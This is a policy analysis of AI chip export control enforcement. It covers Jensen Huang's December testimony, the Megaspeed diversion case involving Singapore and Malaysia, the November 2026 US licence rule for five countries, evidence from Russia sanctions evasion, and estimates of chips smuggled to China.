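Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions in Congress twice in the first week of December. The first session, on 1 December, was a closed interview under oath, and the chairmen of two House committees released the transcript three days later, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The transcript is 253 pages long, and the title of NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) describes one difficulty with using it as evidence.

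The second was a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang acknowledged there for the first time that smugglers had taken advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), he thought this happened further down the supply chain, after computer manufacturers had bought the chips from Nvidia and built them into servers. Asked about companies that rent out computing power, he said identifying the final users was a real problem because "they're not my customers".

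Jensen Huang's admission about smuggling in general was important, but he did not confirm the allegations against Megaspeed. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the committee that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China". He also said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them or would do so. Both statements concern belief, but under the knowledge test in the export rules, investigators would also ask whether Nvidia's staff had consciously disregarded warning signs.

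To McGuire, the most important question is how many chips reached China or Chinese shell companies. Senators repeatedly pressed Jensen Huang on how many had gone to Megaspeed but did not get an answer, and McGuire found his replies evasive. Nvidia may not have a complete figure if other companies built and sold the servers, but it could supply its own sales records, and investigators could compare them with the server makers' records.

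The senators also asked about the American investigation. According to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*, Jensen Huang did not recall any federal official questioning him about smuggling. To his knowledge, no law enforcement agency had asked him to preserve or hand over records. His answers could be consistent with the joint statement, because Commerce could have sent its May 2025 request to Nvidia's lawyers or compliance staff. But the criminal investigation involved one of Nvidia's cloud partners and had been running for more than a year, so it is surprising that he did not recall being questioned.

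A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen Huang or Nvidia. That could change as the investigation continues. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to know why the government had let the sales happen. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, was probably best placed to answer, and the committee authorised a subpoena in case he did not attend a hearing on 17 December.

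### Law, timing and company conduct

One obstacle was Singapore's law, which did not let police investigate the alleged diversion simply as a breach of American controls. They had to look for false declarations instead, and they needed foreign records to prove them. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips only in July 2025, after the companies had moved many servers there. If Singapore had had its own export control on the chips, it could have demanded the end user's name before the servers left, and a false answer would have been easier to prosecute.

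But much of the legal gap lay in American rules, and Singapore could not have closed that part of it. Washington let a company with a new Singaporean owner buy AI chips without a licence, and it had not restricted large-scale rentals to Chinese firms. McGuire points out that American rules also did not stop companies from selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. One such firm, Aivres, an affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur, had been a main supplier to Megaspeed.

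Singapore also learned of the American inquiry late, at least six months after it began. BIS may have had good reason to wait, since a leak could have warned Megaspeed. But Singapore's police had been investigating the same company since February 2025. If BIS had quietly asked them whether they had an open file, the two sides could have agreed on which records to seize before the June visit alerted the company to investigators' interest.

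Singapore then held Alice Huang's passport for eight months. In that time the United States could have charged her and asked Singapore to arrest her, if it had evidence of an offence that Singapore also recognised. Neither government has mentioned such a request. American prosecutors may not have had enough evidence, in which case they were right not to charge her. They may also have needed more time than Singapore could justify keeping her there. Prosecutors who are close to a decision should tell the partner government before it returns a passport, although nobody outside the two governments knows whether they discussed this.

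The United States also waited 17 months after the inspection to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Secrecy is a weak explanation for the delay, because the inspection had already alerted the company. Nvidia's "no sell" decision in June 2025 did not bind other suppliers, and Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips from some of Nvidia's customers. If BIS had enough evidence then, it could have listed Megaspeed immediately or sent those suppliers "is informed" letters, which would have privately required them to get licences.

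McGuire sees a "massive compliance failure" at Nvidia. The warning signs he describes were visible without secret intelligence: Megaspeed had recently changed owners, had no customers and had very little money for a company that planned to spend billions. These signs do not prove that Nvidia broke the law, but Nvidia should have asked who controlled Megaspeed and who was paying. It has since created a chief compliance officer post and a board committee on export controls. Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, some of which it had learned about from recent news reports.

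If Singapore's account is right, Super Micro's cooperation was limited. Singapore's police could not compel an American company to open its files in California, but American investigators could have sought a subpoena for those files and, where the law allowed, shared them with Singapore.

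## US licence requirements as pressure on transit countries

Singapore voluntarily let BIS inspect Megaspeed in June 2025. Cooperation among the Export Enforcement Five is also voluntary. A member that does little may lose its partners' goodwill, but its companies can still buy chips. Under conditional access, a country's supply of chips depends instead on how well its government polices them. In November 2026 the United States moved towards conditional access for five countries, four of them in Southeast Asia.

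### What the November 2026 rule requires

Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them between companies inside one of these countries. Before that, a seller generally needed one only if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another restricted country. BIS justifies the change by citing an "unacceptable risk of diversion" in the five countries. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

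The measure is an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and can be revised after public comment. According to Morrison Foerster, the comment period runs until 19 January 2027, and some shipments already in transit have a 30-day grace period.

The seller needs no licence if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States, but must still report the transaction. If an American cloud company and a Malaysian one both build data centres in Johor, the American company can get its chips without a licence while the Malaysian one waits for BIS to decide. One likely reason for the exemption is that American courts have jurisdiction over the American parent.

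The licence requirement applies however well or badly a government polices chips, and BIS can approve or refuse each sale on its merits. But in the same document, Commerce warns that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and consider penalties against them. These include restrictions on imports from the country, further licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system. Import restrictions could hurt industries that have nothing to do with chips. Commerce may also put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

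The rule's summary does not define what counts as tolerating evasion. The term could cover a government that knows about smuggling and ignores it, one that has no law against it, or one that has too few customs officers to notice it. The summary also does not explain how a country could get off the list.

The rule separately limits renting computing power to Chinese companies. These limits apply above a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 Nvidia H200 chips, wherever in the world the data centre is.

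The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Transit countries may therefore be negotiating with BIS over terms that other parts of the US government control.

The same document formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences worldwide, with terms that varied by country. Some American allies criticised the rule, and the government never enforced it. The new list covers far fewer countries, but it singles them out as diversion risks.

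### Singapore's enforcement mechanism

The day after the announcement, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore could facilitate American checks on companies there if Washington had concerns (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). The same day, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. They agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American technology.

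A week later Lawrence Wong went further, saying that Singapore and the US were working on information sharing and "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement" (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). This would let Singapore help without enforcing American export controls itself, which it refuses to do.

He gave no detailed terms, though several could determine how useful the mechanism is. He did not say whether BIS would get standing permission to inspect companies or have to ask each time, or how much notice a company would receive. It is also unclear whether American officials could see contracts and payment records, and whether Singapore would get information in return. Singapore's police had asked for American help with their Megaspeed inquiry, and Lawrence Wong said that not all of the information was forthcoming,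 a problem that would remain if the mechanism only sent information to Washington.

Access to records may matter more than access to buildings. Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its global revenue to Singapore, but only 1 percent of the chips were used there, according to 2025 figures that Tham reports. The vast majority of chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, because companies there buy them for delivery elsewhere. An inspector in Singapore would therefore find few of the chips but might find contracts showing who ordered them and where they were supposed to go. Lawrence Wong acknowledged that even the Singaporean government lacks full information about their final destinations.

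Judging by these figures, the licence requirement also puts limited pressure on Singapore. Lawrence Wong thought the country could manage the effect on transshipment and was more concerned about the supply of chips to its own companies and data centres.

### How Malaysia's permit works

Malaysia has required a permit for trade in high-end American AI chips since 14 July 2025. The trade ministry's announcement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (MITI, 2025), covers both exports and chips that only pass through the country. The ministry relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all provision for goods not on Malaysia's list of controlled items. A company that knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will misuse such goods must notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting them or moving them through Malaysia.

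Malaysia's trade ministry announced that all shipments of US-origin AI chips need a permit, but the legal section behind the requirement depends on knowledge or suspicion. A trader could argue that it suspected nothing and therefore had no duty to notify anyone. Listing the chips by name would remove that argument. The ministry was considering such a listing in 2025 and described the permit as a way to close gaps in the meantime, according to The Star's *Miti imposes permit requirement on US-origin AI chip exports* (2025).

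The permit gives Malaysian customs officers a local reason to stop a server. Previously, they had one only if someone had broken another law. But the permit applies only when chips leave or pass through Malaysia. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that the country requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres disclose their users. The table compares the permit with the new American requirement.

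| What happens | US licence | Malaysian permit |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier sends AI servers to a Malaysian-owned data centre | Required | Not required |
| A supplier sends them to an American-owned data centre in Malaysia | Not required, but the seller must report the sale | Not required |
| One Malaysian company sells servers to another, and they stay in Malaysia | Required | Not required |
| Servers pass through Kuala Lumpur airport on their way to another country | Depends on the destination and buyer | Required |
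| A data centre in Malaysia sends its servers to China | Required | Required |

Customs officers enforced the permit rule in October 2026, when they found 30 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The servers, worth 49.5 million ringgit (about $12 million), had been declared as electronic components and were being shipped from one unnamed Asian country to another. According to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026), customs suspected that the network behind the shipment was also responsible for an attempt foiled in June. The network was linked to at least five cases, with seizures totalling more than 100 million ringgit.

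These seizures are good evidence that Malaysia enforces the permit requirement. Because Malaysia chose to cover goods in transit, officers could act even in a free trade zone. But if each server held eight chips, the October shipment contained 240, compared with an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Customs did not say how many shipments it had missed, and probably could not have known.

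### Malaysia's response to the American rule

Malaysia's position shifted in the days before the rule. On 10 November, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence and no foreign government had made a formal request. Three days later, with American controls widely expected, his ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether chips imported into Malaysia had since left. Singapore says it asked the destination countries for help in its own inquiry, but Malaysia might not have counted this as a formal request if it was made informally between police or customs officers.

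After the announcement, Johari said operators should comply with the American rule. His ministry planned to notify all 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had explained the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*, 2026). A deputy minister also announced a review of past shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports*, 2026).

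By December, Johari was complaining that Malaysia did not know which firms were importing the chips. He had asked Washington for a list, and he asked parliament how the United States could expect Malaysia to enforce the rules without that information, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

His complaint is partly fair. Sellers, server makers and American investigators may know about buyers that Malaysian customs cannot identify from a broad tariff code. But Malaysia could collect much of this information itself by requiring importers to register AI servers and name their owners. Washington may not have a complete list of buyers either, because most sales to Malaysian companies needed no American licence until November.

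Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has set limits on what Malaysia will accept. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he would let Washington require American companies that make chips in Malaysia to export them only to the United States, but he would not stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing and producing chips for their own markets. These conditions cover chips made in Malaysia, not the licences for chips sent there, but Anwar's answer shows that he will not exclude Chinese business altogether. On 6 December he called the restrictions worrying but said the situation was under control for now, and he assigned two ministers to assess their impact (Malaysiakini, *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions*, 2026).

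### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Thai officials reacted more calmly. The Finance Ministry said companies might wait somewhat longer for chips but there was no need to panic, according to the Thai news site Posttoday (2026). The ministry thought the rule fitted Thailand's own efforts to bring order to its data centre industry. *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (Thailand Business News, 2026) reported that the central bank expected a limited impact. These statements concern the economy and do not commit Thailand to any new checks on chips.

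Indonesia and Brazil face the same licence requirement, but the other three governments' reactions are weak evidence of how these two will respond. Singapore and Malaysia were already investigating AI chip shipments when the rule appeared and had specific cases to discuss with Washington.

### Why pressure might produce cooperation

The argument for conditional access assumes that a transit government can act against diversion in ways the United States cannot. The Kuala Lumpur seizures support this. BIS could not have searched the airport's free trade zone, but Malaysian customs did so under Malaysian law.

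Using licence requirements as pressure also assumes that the transit country's government has been doing less than it could because policing chips brings it little benefit. This fits Malaysia fairly well. Data centres attracted RM95.8 billion of investment in the first half of 2026, nearly 44 percent of all approved investment, and industry sources told Teoh that about half of their capacity served the Chinese market. A government has little reason to question such customers if it faces no consequences for failing to do so. The assumption fits Singapore less well, because its police began investigating in February 2025 without a foreign request.

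The threatened loss also has to be greater than what the government gives up by cooperating. For Malaysia it probably is if the government is asked to stop smuggled servers at an airport, because an industry that has attracted nearly $100 billion since 2021 depends on chips that the United States controls. An investment banker told Teoh, "if the GPUs can't come in, you can't even offer any compute". But if Washington asked Malaysia to turn away all Chinese customers, the industry could lose about half its business, and the threat might not be enough.

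The rule is weakest on the last premise, that the government expects better treatment if it cooperates and worse if it does not. Singapore had investigated several companies and Malaysia had introduced a permit, yet both face the same licence requirement as countries that may have done less. BIS could still reward them by approving licences faster or taking them off the list, but nobody has promised this, so a government cannot plan around it.

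Malaysia's permit is the best evidence for the overall argument, because the government introduced it after American pressure and later used it to seize servers. Singapore's offer to facilitate checks is weaker evidence because Singapore had already allowed a check the year before. The new part of the offer may be a permanent mechanism for checks. The timing suggests that the rule helped bring this about, although the publicity around Megaspeed also gave Singapore a reason to act.

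The permit also came before the licence requirement, when Malaysia could still hope to avoid one. Now that the requirement is in force, the remaining pressure comes from the threat of harsher penalties or the prospect of relief.

### Costs for governments that were already acting

The rule burdens Singapore and Malaysia, although both were already investigating. Bankers told Teoh that lenders had paused about half of the financing for planned Malaysian data centres, and expected delays of up to six months. The pause came before the rule, so it reflects uncertainty and the Megaspeed scandal as well as the expected controls. In early December, Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told its server suppliers to halt shipments while it adapted to the new requirements. Honest buyers would bear much of the harm from such a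 halt.

Local companies also have to compete with American ones that need no licence. The Nation's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) points out that this could give American cloud companies an advantage in Thailand. The exception may increase the pressure on transit countries' governments, because local operators will ask them to get the requirement lifted. It may also convince them that Washington is protecting American business, which would make them less willing to help with enforcement.

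Supporters of the rule can reply that investigating past shipments does not prevent new ones, and that a licence requirement lets BIS examine a buyer before the chips leave. This is a good argument for Malaysia, which does not license imports and whose permit does nothing about a false buyer until the servers move again. For Singapore, it justifies checking buyers but not threatening penalties, since Singapore did not receive all the information it had asked for.

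### Will the trade move elsewhere?

Smugglers can respond by using a country not on the list. The rule is too recent for trade figures to show whether this is happening, but Megaspeed's change of ownership within weeks of the 2023 rules suggests how quickly a company can adapt.

The list is likely to be more effective against large data centres with hidden Chinese owners than against traders who repack servers and ship them on. The 30 servers seized in October only had to pass through an airport, and a trader could send the next consignment through another airport within days. The owner of a data centre with thousands of chips would need much longer to move it.

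Commerce can extend licence requirements to new countries as smugglers move there, but only after it notices the move. Each extension also applies to all of the country's legitimate buyers. A worldwide requirement would leave smugglers fewer places to go, but the United States has just repealed one after industry and allies complained.

### Will governments report less?

A customs service that announces a seizure also reveals that smugglers use its port. Malaysia announced one on 28 October, and less than three weeks later BIS named the country as a diversion risk. The seizure may not have influenced that decision, but officials in other countries could still conclude that it is safer to send a suspicious shipment back quietly. US investigators would then not get the serial numbers and company names that could have led them to the rest of the network.

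Malaysia has so far become more open. It announced a review of past shipments and admitted in parliament that it did not know who was importing the chips. But it was already on the list by then, so it had less to lose by being candid. The concern that countries will become less open is greater for those that Commerce has not yet named.

Commerce could reduce the risk by defining what it means to "tolerate evasion". For example, it could promise not to count a shipment against a government that found it, reported it and shared the evidence. The promise would not cover governments that hid cases or refused to investigate, and Commerce would still need its own sources to identify them.

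### Cotton's case for help and McGuire's for tighter rules

In October 2025, a year before the rule, Senator Cotton proposed a more cooperative approach to Malaysia. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, he credited Malaysian officials with beginning to crack down on diversion and asked the department to give them guidance and information. He particularly wanted the department to help them screen foreign investment and identify companies' ultimate owners, so they could check new data centres for links to the Chinese Communist Party.

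This would help where pressure alone cannot. An official who sees only the name of a newly registered company may not know that a Chinese firm controls it, even if the government wants to keep its supply of chips. Cotton also argued that less smuggling would mean more business for American companies in the region. But help works only if the government is willing to use it, and Malaysia might not turn away a large investor because of an ownership check. Combining help with a credible threat would probably be more effective than either alone.

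McGuire puts more weight on the rules themselves. He calls the November rule a "positive step" because it requires licences in the five countries and restricts the rental of chips to Chinese companies. He also thinks the scandal showed the risks of leaving enforcement to private companies, and a licence requirement addresses this by having BIS make a decision it had previously left to sellers. He still wants further measures. Pressure on Malaysia does not close the gap he identified for Chinese firms inside the United States. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill he expects Congress to pass, would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips from China for at least 18 months, but it would not close that gap either.

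McGuire also wants investigators to work with Nvidia and its customers to find out how many chips went to each data centre in Southeast Asia. Their findings would include much of the list Johari requested. American confidentiality rules could delay sharing it, and investigators would want to leave out companies they were still watching. Even a partial list would give Malaysian officials specific buildings to visit, and Washington could then judge Malaysia's government by whether it visited them.

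## Whether enforcement cooperation reduces diversion

Malaysian officials who visited every data centre on such a list might find missing servers and charge the owners. They still would not know whether fewer chips were reaching China, because the smugglers could already be buying through a company in another country. Cooperation lowers the total only if four premises hold:

1. Sellers or agencies can recognise diversion.
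2. The information reaches someone able to act on it.
3. That person or agency acts.
4. Smugglers cannot cheaply replace the routes they lose.

A failure at any point lets the chips through. If each of the four premises held independently in 75% of cases, cooperation would permanently stop only about a third of diversion (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32).

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
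| Recognition | Random inspections turn up few schemes that the warning signs missed | Large schemes run for years before anyone notices |
| Information | Tips arrive before the goods leave | Two agencies investigate one company without knowing it |
| Action | Most good tips lead to a hold, a refusal or a charge | Files lapse |
| Replacement | Total imports fall and prices rise | Imports recover through new countries at similar prices |

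Individual cases can test the first three premises. The fourth concerns the whole trade, so it needs trade data.

### Detection and action in known cases

Smugglers can get even a very large order past a seller's checks. A broker who called himself William arranged to supply $120 million worth of servers to a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory site inspection by Nvidia's staff, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) still counts its 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled. Smugglers prepared for such inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attaching them to other machines, according to a news investigation cited in Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee.

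The record on information sharing is mixed. A BIS analyst in Ottawa helped stop a shipment of drone antennas in Alaska, but Singapore investigated Megaspeed for more than four months without knowing that BIS was investigating it too.

Agencies also fail to use what they have. BIS left some companies off its internal watch list even though it could not complete checks on them. *EU Technology Trade Sanctions on Russia*, a report by the campaign coalition B4Ukraine, describes many investigations but few prosecutions in the EU. The coalition blames incomplete lists of goods, weak requirements to check customers, and catch-all clauses that require prosecutors to show a great deal about what the exporter knew.

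These examples show that each of the first three premises sometimes fails, but not how often, because they include only detected schemes.

### How far Russia's imports fell

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so researchers mostly add up what other countries report selling to it. Using this method, Risinger and colleagues found in July 2026 that Russia's imports of goods on the Common High Priority List had fallen by more than half in value and stayed down. Direct sales from the countries that imposed controls had almost disappeared. China's share rose from 25–30 percent before the war to 75–85 percent.

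Before the war, Russia bought most of its tier 1 integrated circuits from the Netherlands, about $20 million worth a month in 2021. These purchases jumped to $63 million in December 2021, which Risinger and colleagues interpret as stockpiling before the invasion. Hong Kong then became the largest source, but its recorded sales were well below what Dutch suppliers alone had sold. For processors and "other" integrated circuits, Hong Kong rather than mainland China took over the coalition's sales. The researchers think this could mean that most of the chips still come from coalition companies and pass through Hong Kong.

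An earlier KSE study was much less encouraging. According to a summary in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Challenges of export controls enforcement*, Russia's imports of battlefield goods had recovered to only 10 percent below their pre-sanctions level by 2023. Almost half of these imports in the first ten months of 2023 came from companies based in coalition countries.

The two results probably differ because they come from different data. For 2023, researchers could still obtain fairly complete Russian import records, which include shipments that exporting countries do not report. Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that their method undercounts evasion because it misses such shipments. Some of the recorded fall may reflect less reporting, since a country under American pressure has a reason to keep these sales out of its statistics.

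But if prices rose, a 10 percent fall in value means a larger fall in quantity. If average prices had risen by half, Russia would have received about 40 percent fewer goods (0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 0.6). Prices for some chips rose much more than that. The credit insurer Atradius cites research showing that, between 2021 and 2023, Russian import prices rose 2.2 times for products of the American chip maker Analog Devices and 2.6 times for those of Texas Instruments.

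### Rerouted goods and substitutes

Russian buyers can replace a lost supplier by buying the same Western chip through an intermediary or by buying a different chip from a company that the controls do not reach. Allied enforcement can hinder purchases through intermediaries, but it can do little about a Chinese factory selling its own products.

Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2024), in *Decision to leave*, separated the two using brand names. Their records of individual Russian imports from 2016 to the end of 2023 listed the trademark and the trader's country. They compared Western brands with brands from neutral countries in the same product category, before and after March 2022.

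Western brands sold by neutral traders replaced about a fifth of the lost direct trade in industrial and dual-use goods. Neutral brands replaced another 23 percent in dual-use goods and 39 percent in industrial goods, which left more than half of the lost dual-use trade unreplaced. Almost a quarter of Russia's imports of Western brands involved combinations of product, brand and exporting country that had not existed before the sanctions, which shows how quickly traders found new routes.

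*EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) extended the period to 2024 but used ordinary trade statistics, which do not identify brands. It estimates that the embargo cut the EU's direct exports of high-priority goods to Russia by 93 percent. For all the goods the EU had restricted, it found that Russia-friendly countries offset about half of the EU's reduction in 2022 and nearly all of it in 2023. These offsets are measured by value, so they overstate the recovery in quantity if Russia was paying more for each item.

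Ito also tested whether countries that imported more of a product from the EU then exported more of it to Russia. They usually did, but the effects were small, and he concludes that most of the growth came from substitute suppliers.

The table shows his results for high-priority goods alongside other evidence on each route. The growth figures compare a country's sales to Russia with its other exports. The next column shows how much a country's sales of a product to Russia rose when its imports of that product from the EU rose by 1 percent.

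| Route | Growth in sales to Russia | Link to imports from the EU | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 1.7 times | 0.03% | About three quarters of recorded supply |
| Turkey | 4.0 times | 0.08% | A leading seller of Western brands to Russia |
| India | 4.9 times | 0.09% | Sales of electronics soared and collapsed in 2024 |
| Caspian countries | 1.8 times | 0.02% for Kazakhstan, none for Azerbaijan | Network equipment stands out in exports to Kazakhstan |
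| Hong Kong | No estimate | No estimate | Largest recorded source of tier 1 chips |
| United Arab Emirates | No estimate | No estimate | About 5 percent of supply in 2023; publishes no product-level data |

Ito's finding that little trade was rerouted is less well supported for chips than for other goods. He follows goods that leave the EU, but an American company's chip may go from a factory in Asia to a Hong Kong trader without passing through Europe. His analysis also leaves out Hong Kong, where the evidence of rerouted chips is strongest.

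Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner (2025), in *Dodging Trade Sanctions?*, looked for rerouting across 122 countries, using 44 product codes from the priority list. They compared how Russia-friendly and neutral countries' exports to Russia and to everyone else changed after the invasion. If Russia were simply turning to new suppliers, both groups should have increased their exports to it. The Russia-friendly group became 20 percentage points more likely to export a given military product to Russia, and Western countries became 4 points more likely to sell such products to that group. Together, these results are good evidence of evasion, but they show only whether a country exported a product at all, not how much got through.

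Some goods that leave the EU declared for countries such as Kazakhstan enter Russia on the way and stay there. *Economic Sanctions and Intermediated Trade* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2025) estimates that goods that disappear in this way account for about half of the abnormal rise in EU and British exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Kazakh customs officers cannot stop goods that never reach them, but if Kazakhstan shared its import records, EU officials could see which exporters' goods repeatedly went missing.

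Researchers disagree about how important Central Asia is as a diversion route. Eurasianet's *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions-busting* (2026) describes a watchdog group's finding that the region is a key conduit for Russia's military procurement. Risinger and colleagues see little evidence that coalition countries rerouted their former sales through Russia's customs union on a large scale. Both could be right, because a small supply of a critical component may matter a great deal to a missile factory but barely show in trade totals.

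### What higher prices show

Smugglers should charge more if they have to set up new companies, bribe officials or risk losing cargo. Higher prices, which Russia has been paying, are therefore some evidence that a lost route was expensive to replace.

In *From sanctions to price surges*, a study for the Bank of Finland, Korhonen and Simola (2025) found that prices of sanctioned goods rose sharply even when the seller's country had imposed no sanctions. According to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025), the price of Chinese exports of these goods to Russia rose by 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for similar goods that China sold elsewhere. *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* (Ma 2025) reports, for example, that the value of China's ball bearing exports to Russia rose by 76 percent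 while the quantity fell by 13 percent, so the unit price doubled.

A senior Western sanctions official told the Financial Times that such mark-ups limit Russia's ability to get sensitive technology. That would be true for a buyer with a fixed budget, who could afford only 53 percent as many goods after an 87 percent price increase. But a missile factory may not have a fixed budget. If it needs a $5 microcontroller, it will pay $13, because the chip is a tiny part of the missile's cost. A price rise that discourages a factory from buying a lathe may have no effect on its chip purchases.

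Risinger and colleagues found an even larger gap. In 2025, Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid, a premium of about 300 percent. But Russia was already paying a premium in 2021, possibly because it bought better products or smaller quantities. The premium was smallest in tiers 1 and 2, the goods that allied governments most want to stop. Across all suppliers, Russia's premium over the world price was below 50 percent for most of the war, and it seems to have fallen recently.

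The researchers warn that these results depend heavily on method. They capped the many implausible prices in the customs records, and an average for a product code mixes cheap and expensive models. The Texas Instruments and Analog Devices figures are more informative about Western chips because they track specific manufacturers, but they end in 2023.

High prices are also not evidence that enforcement is catching anyone. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?*, attribute a 3 percent rise in Russia's import prices to freight and insurance and find that exporters raised their own prices by 9 percent on average. They conclude that the cost of getting around sanctions does not explain the overall increase, and that exporters were mainly taking larger margins. A Chinese machine-tool maker can take a larger margin once its German competitors have left the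 market, even if no official inspects a shipment. The controls would then have caused the price rise, and enforcement would account only for any part that reflects the risk of getting caught.

### Why a chip's manufacture date matters

Almost all the foreign components found on the battlefield came from companies based in coalition countries, according to the KSE study of 2023. Two British think tanks, the Royal United Services Institute in 2022 and the International Institute for Strategic Studies in 2025, also documented Russia's reliance on foreign parts, as Ito notes. These finds show that Russia obtained the chips, but not that it did so after the controls began.

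Many chip makers print a date code on the package, often with two digits for the year and two for the week. A chip marked 2318 would come from the 18th week of 2023. Unless someone has altered the marking, that chip reached Russia after the restrictions, so somebody diverted it. A chip from 2019 is much weaker evidence of diversion, because it could have come from Russia's stockpile, perhaps from the large Dutch deliveries of December 2021. But it could also have sat in a wholesaler's warehouse in Asia until 2024, so its age does not rule out a sale after the restrictions.

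The age of recovered parts is a more useful measure of enforcement than their number, which rises when Russia fires more missiles or when technicians examine more wreckage. If missiles made in 2026 mostly contained chips from 2025, Russia would be getting new stock within months. If the typical chip were getting older each year, that would suggest Russia was running down its reserves or buying leftovers. Investigators would need to sample the wreckage consistently and ask the manufacturer who first bought each chip.

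### How many AI chips smugglers have taken to China

Tavenner's interview for Georgetown's CSET attributes the figure of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 to "one estimate", almost certainly Epoch AI's, which has a median of 466,000 for the two years. An estimate by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk uses a different unit, so it is a less likely source, although its number, 452,000, is closer.

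That unit is the H100-equivalent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in this unit is its peak speed at 8-bit calculations divided by that of Nvidia's H100, so one newer chip can count as two or more. The table lists the units separately and gives 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | Chips, both years | H100-equivalents, both years |
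|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | None | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | Based on CNAS | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The first of these models came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) described its result as an extrapolation from known cases and gave a rounded median of 140,000 chips for 2024. The three estimates are close, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

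Epoch AI made two separate calculations. The first starts with the diversion alleged in indictments or by journalists, which totals about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may not have reached China. They then scaled it up to account for undetected cases, assuming that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion is detected, with a median of 25 percent. They based that range partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

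The second calculation is based on sales within China, where selling smuggled chips is legal and sellers advertise. The researchers multiplied the number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by annual sales of roughly 200 to 12,000 chips each, then added an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first calculation. The agreement is some reassurance, but both ranges are so wide that some overlap was to be expected.

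Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the alleged diversion in H100-equivalents. One involves servers made by Super Micro, and the other involves Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia catalogued equipment containing about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 as allegedly missing, although its model includes the possibility that none of them went to China. A proper count of Megaspeed's machines could change the estimate considerably.

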